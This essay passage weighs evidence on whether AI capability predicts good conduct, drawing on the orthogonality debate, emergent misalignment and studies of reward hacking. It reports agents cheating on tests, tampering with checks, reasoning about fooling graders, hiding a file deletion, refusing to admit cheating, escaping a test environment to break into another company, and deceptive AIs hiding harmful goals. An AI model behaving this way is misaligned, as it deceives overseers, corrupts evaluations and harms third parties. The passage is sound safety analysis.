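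People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, which might suggest that an AI would too. Dung suggests two reasons to doubt this. A person's final goals may really be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody gives up after reflection. An AI's goals may also come from a process separate from its reasoning, so intelligence and final goals could be orthogonal in AI even if they are not in people.

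### Trained models are a different population

Nobody chose the goals of the Swedish conscripts, but AI developers try to shape what a language model does at every stage. They typically train it to predict a huge amount of text, then reward it for answers and actions the company prefers, and then decide whether to release it. A correlation between capability and conduct among models therefore depends partly on how companies behave. The most capable models may be the best behaved if the companies with the most money also work hardest on safety, or the worst behaved if companies neglect safety to get ahead.

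The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020, in a passage Dung quotes, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, nobody could easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Part of Railton's evidence was that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits.

Railton's hypothesis is about what would happen by default, and he did not claim that every superintelligence must be moral. It therefore threatens independence but not the compatibility claim. He also seems to take the risk from AI seriously, since Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, list him among the signatories of a public statement on it. The evidence from psychopaths is fairly weak. Michels found only a slight link between psychopathy and general intelligence, though psychopaths may have trouble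 with particular kinds of learning.

Dung's evidence for the opposite view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Developers can reward a program for doing almost anything, and it can become very good at doing it. Programs that play video games sometimes become skilled at the silly goal of collecting points forever by going round in circles, instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

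However, Dung notes that rewards must not come too rarely, and that nobody knows whether a program could learn a wide range of difficult real-world skills from just any reward. A comment on *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* points out that in the game Minecraft, rewarding a program only for beating the game fails in practice. It works much better to reward exploring and finding new resources, even though those are not what the developer ultimately wants. The commenter concludes that goals and ability are not independent within this training method, because some goals make it easier to become capable.

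If the commenter is right, Railton could also be right that a capable mind needs certain values, but wrong about which ones. A love of exploring and collecting resources does not make anyone kind. Göring, for example, was eager to collect resources but was also cruel.

### Do language models absorb decent values from text?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a more specific reason to expect decent values in language models. These models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and most public writing assumes ordinary morality. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". The paper argues that a language model designing a paperclip factory would likewise never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

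The paper also argues that no real intelligence could work without such values. Its example is a 500-word answer written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could score them all against a goal, so a mind must already have some sense of which possibilities deserve attention. According to the paper, values provide that sense in both people and language models, so an AI with a single goal and no other values would have no way to narrow down the possibilities.

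Chess is a good counterexample. By the paper's own figures, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give some 4 × 10^88 ways a game could go. Chess programs can't examine them all, yet they beat every human player by concentrating on promising moves. Their criteria for choosing those moves have nothing to do with kindness. Eichmann also knew which facts about trains and timetables were relevant to his work. So a capable mind may well need some preferences about where to look, but those preferences don't have to be morally decent.

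The argument from text is better because it includes a way for a model to acquire decent values. But people also write about fraud, torture and war, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to predict what a villain will say. Companies then train their models further by rewarding results. According to the paper itself, strong pressure to maximise one measure encourages an AI to exploit loopholes. So the moral habits a model picks up from text might not last through the rest of its training.

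### Would competition change what AIs want?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it argues that arbitrary goals would not survive among AIs that compete and improve themselves. An AI devoted to paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as it learned new physics. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more successful but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither problem. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stand for a long time but will never right itself once it falls.

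How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose that caring about paperclips makes an AI grow 1 percent less than its rival in each generation. It would still be about 90 percent as large as the rival after 10 generations, but less than a thousandth as large after 700. If it gained control of everything in the tenth generation, the competition would end and it could go on caring about paperclips.

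The essay treats this kind of early victory as the best objection to its argument, and replies that even a ruler without rivals would need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. That is true, but an AI could use intelligence for these jobs without wanting it for its own sake. It is also unclear how often new knowledge changes goals. Learning quantum mechanics overturns a student's everyday picture of matter, but it generally doesn't change what music they like.

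A reader pointed out that ants are successful without being very clever, and suggested that competition might favour large numbers of simple AIs that copy themselves quickly. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

If the essay is right, competition would make AIs converge on wanting more intelligence. Capability and goals would then be strongly dependent, but competition would not make the AIs kind, and the author expressly does not promise that people would survive.

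People could try to do the selecting themselves. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI improved slowly and people deleted every system that misbehaved, the survivors might become friendlier, but only if the AIs were not deceptive. Suppose 10 of 100 AIs have harmful goals, and five of those can hide them. Deleting the five that misbehave lowers the share with harmful goals from 10 percent to about 5 percent, but all the harmful AIs that remain can hide their goals.

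### What tests of AI models have found

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models an overall capability score and compared it with the models' scores on tests that developers use to measure safety. Many of the safety scores rose strongly with capability, including those on a test of whether a model could tell right from wrong in short descriptions of people's conduct. But scores showed no such rise on a test that recorded whether models lied, stole or hurt others in text adventure games.

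More capable models were therefore better at identifying what people consider wrong, but not clearly better at avoiding it. This fits Dung's distinction between moral understanding and motivation. But the models are now old, and developers have since changed their training methods a good deal.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for something like goals. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Larger models answered more consistently, and more capable models had more similar preferences. Some shared preferences were troubling. For example, some models valued people's lives differently depending on which country they came from.

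This is evidence of convergence, and so against independence. But companies train their models on much of the same text by similar methods, which could make the models alike even if capability plays no part. Stating a preference is also easy when the answer has no consequences.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported the experiment that gave Aaronson hope. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained similar code but the user said it was for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

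The retrained model could still hold a conversation and write programs, so a small amount of training had changed its behaviour far more than its ability. Developers can evidently produce models that are similarly capable but behave quite differently. The orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect this kind of variation, but the result doesn't show how often developers will produce harmful models by accident.

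Later work has concentrated on reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes invented tasks that train models to cheat in fairly harmless ways, and reports that the cheating generalised. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The article also reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

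Breaking into another company's computers takes skill, so this is a real case of a capable AI system acting harmfully. As with Göring, however, the harm seems to have been a means to something else, here a good score.

### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the cheating rates of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gave each model 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

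| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and all of these models are very capable by the standards of a few years ago. A customer who knew only that a model is capable could therefore infer little about whether it cheats. Knowing its developer would help more, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. It would still be an imperfect guide, because the rates for Google DeepMind's models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

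These rates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn decent values from text and then simply act on them, because the training data for all these models presumably included many sentences condemning dishonesty.

A correlation between the 20 cheating rates and a measure of capability could be due to chance. With 20 unrelated models whose cheating rates were independent of capability, a correlation of 0.44 or stronger, positive or negative, would still appear about one time in twenty. Models from one company share data, methods and staff, so they are not unrelated. If the 20 models amounted to only five separate cases, a correlation of 0.88 or stronger would appear that often.

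Differences between companies could even reverse the trend. Here are two imaginary companies with five models each:

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 1 model, cheats in 2% of runs | 4 models, each cheats in 4% |
| Careless company | 4 models, each cheats in 40% | 1 model, cheats in 60% |
| Average of all models | 32% | 15% |

Larger models cheat more than smaller ones within each company, but less than half as often on average across companies, because the careful company made most of the larger models. Someone who saw only the combined averages might conclude that greater capability makes AI more honest.

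### Why cheating rates are weak evidence about goals

A low average can also hide a problem. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 percent. Even an agent that never cheated in any of the 25 might still cheat in perhaps one in nine new scenarios. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents powered by the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Earlier that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

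The same model can behave very differently depending on what the agents around it do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A single cheating rate for a model therefore leaves out a lot about its surroundings, as a single crime rate for a person would.

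How often an AI system cheats also depends on opportunity. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the evaluation. Simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit, without changing the models themselves, cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative drop of 88 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent.

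A low rate of cheating may only reflect a lack of opportunity, as with scientists who never had the chance to do evil, since an agent has to find a shortcut before it can take it. Suppose a weak model finds a shortcut in 10 percent of tasks and always takes it, while a strong model finds one in 80 percent of tasks and takes it a quarter of the time. The strong model cheats in 20 percent of tasks and the weak one in 10 percent, although the strong model is much less likely to cheat when it finds a shortcut.

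It is also hard to tell why an agent took a shortcut. In 72 percent of the cheating cases in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some of these agents may have misunderstood what the user wanted, much as some perpetrators may have believed their own propaganda. But misunderstanding can't explain every case, because MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning.

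In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the worry that small-scale cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. The studies in which cheating spread from one task to others give this some support. But an agent that recognises a test might cheat because it treats the test as a game, or behave well because it expects someone to be watching.

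Greater ability can also make a model look more honest than it is. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. A very capable model may cheat less because it can usually solve the task without cheating, just as able teenagers in Norway may have stolen less because they could expect well-paid legal jobs.
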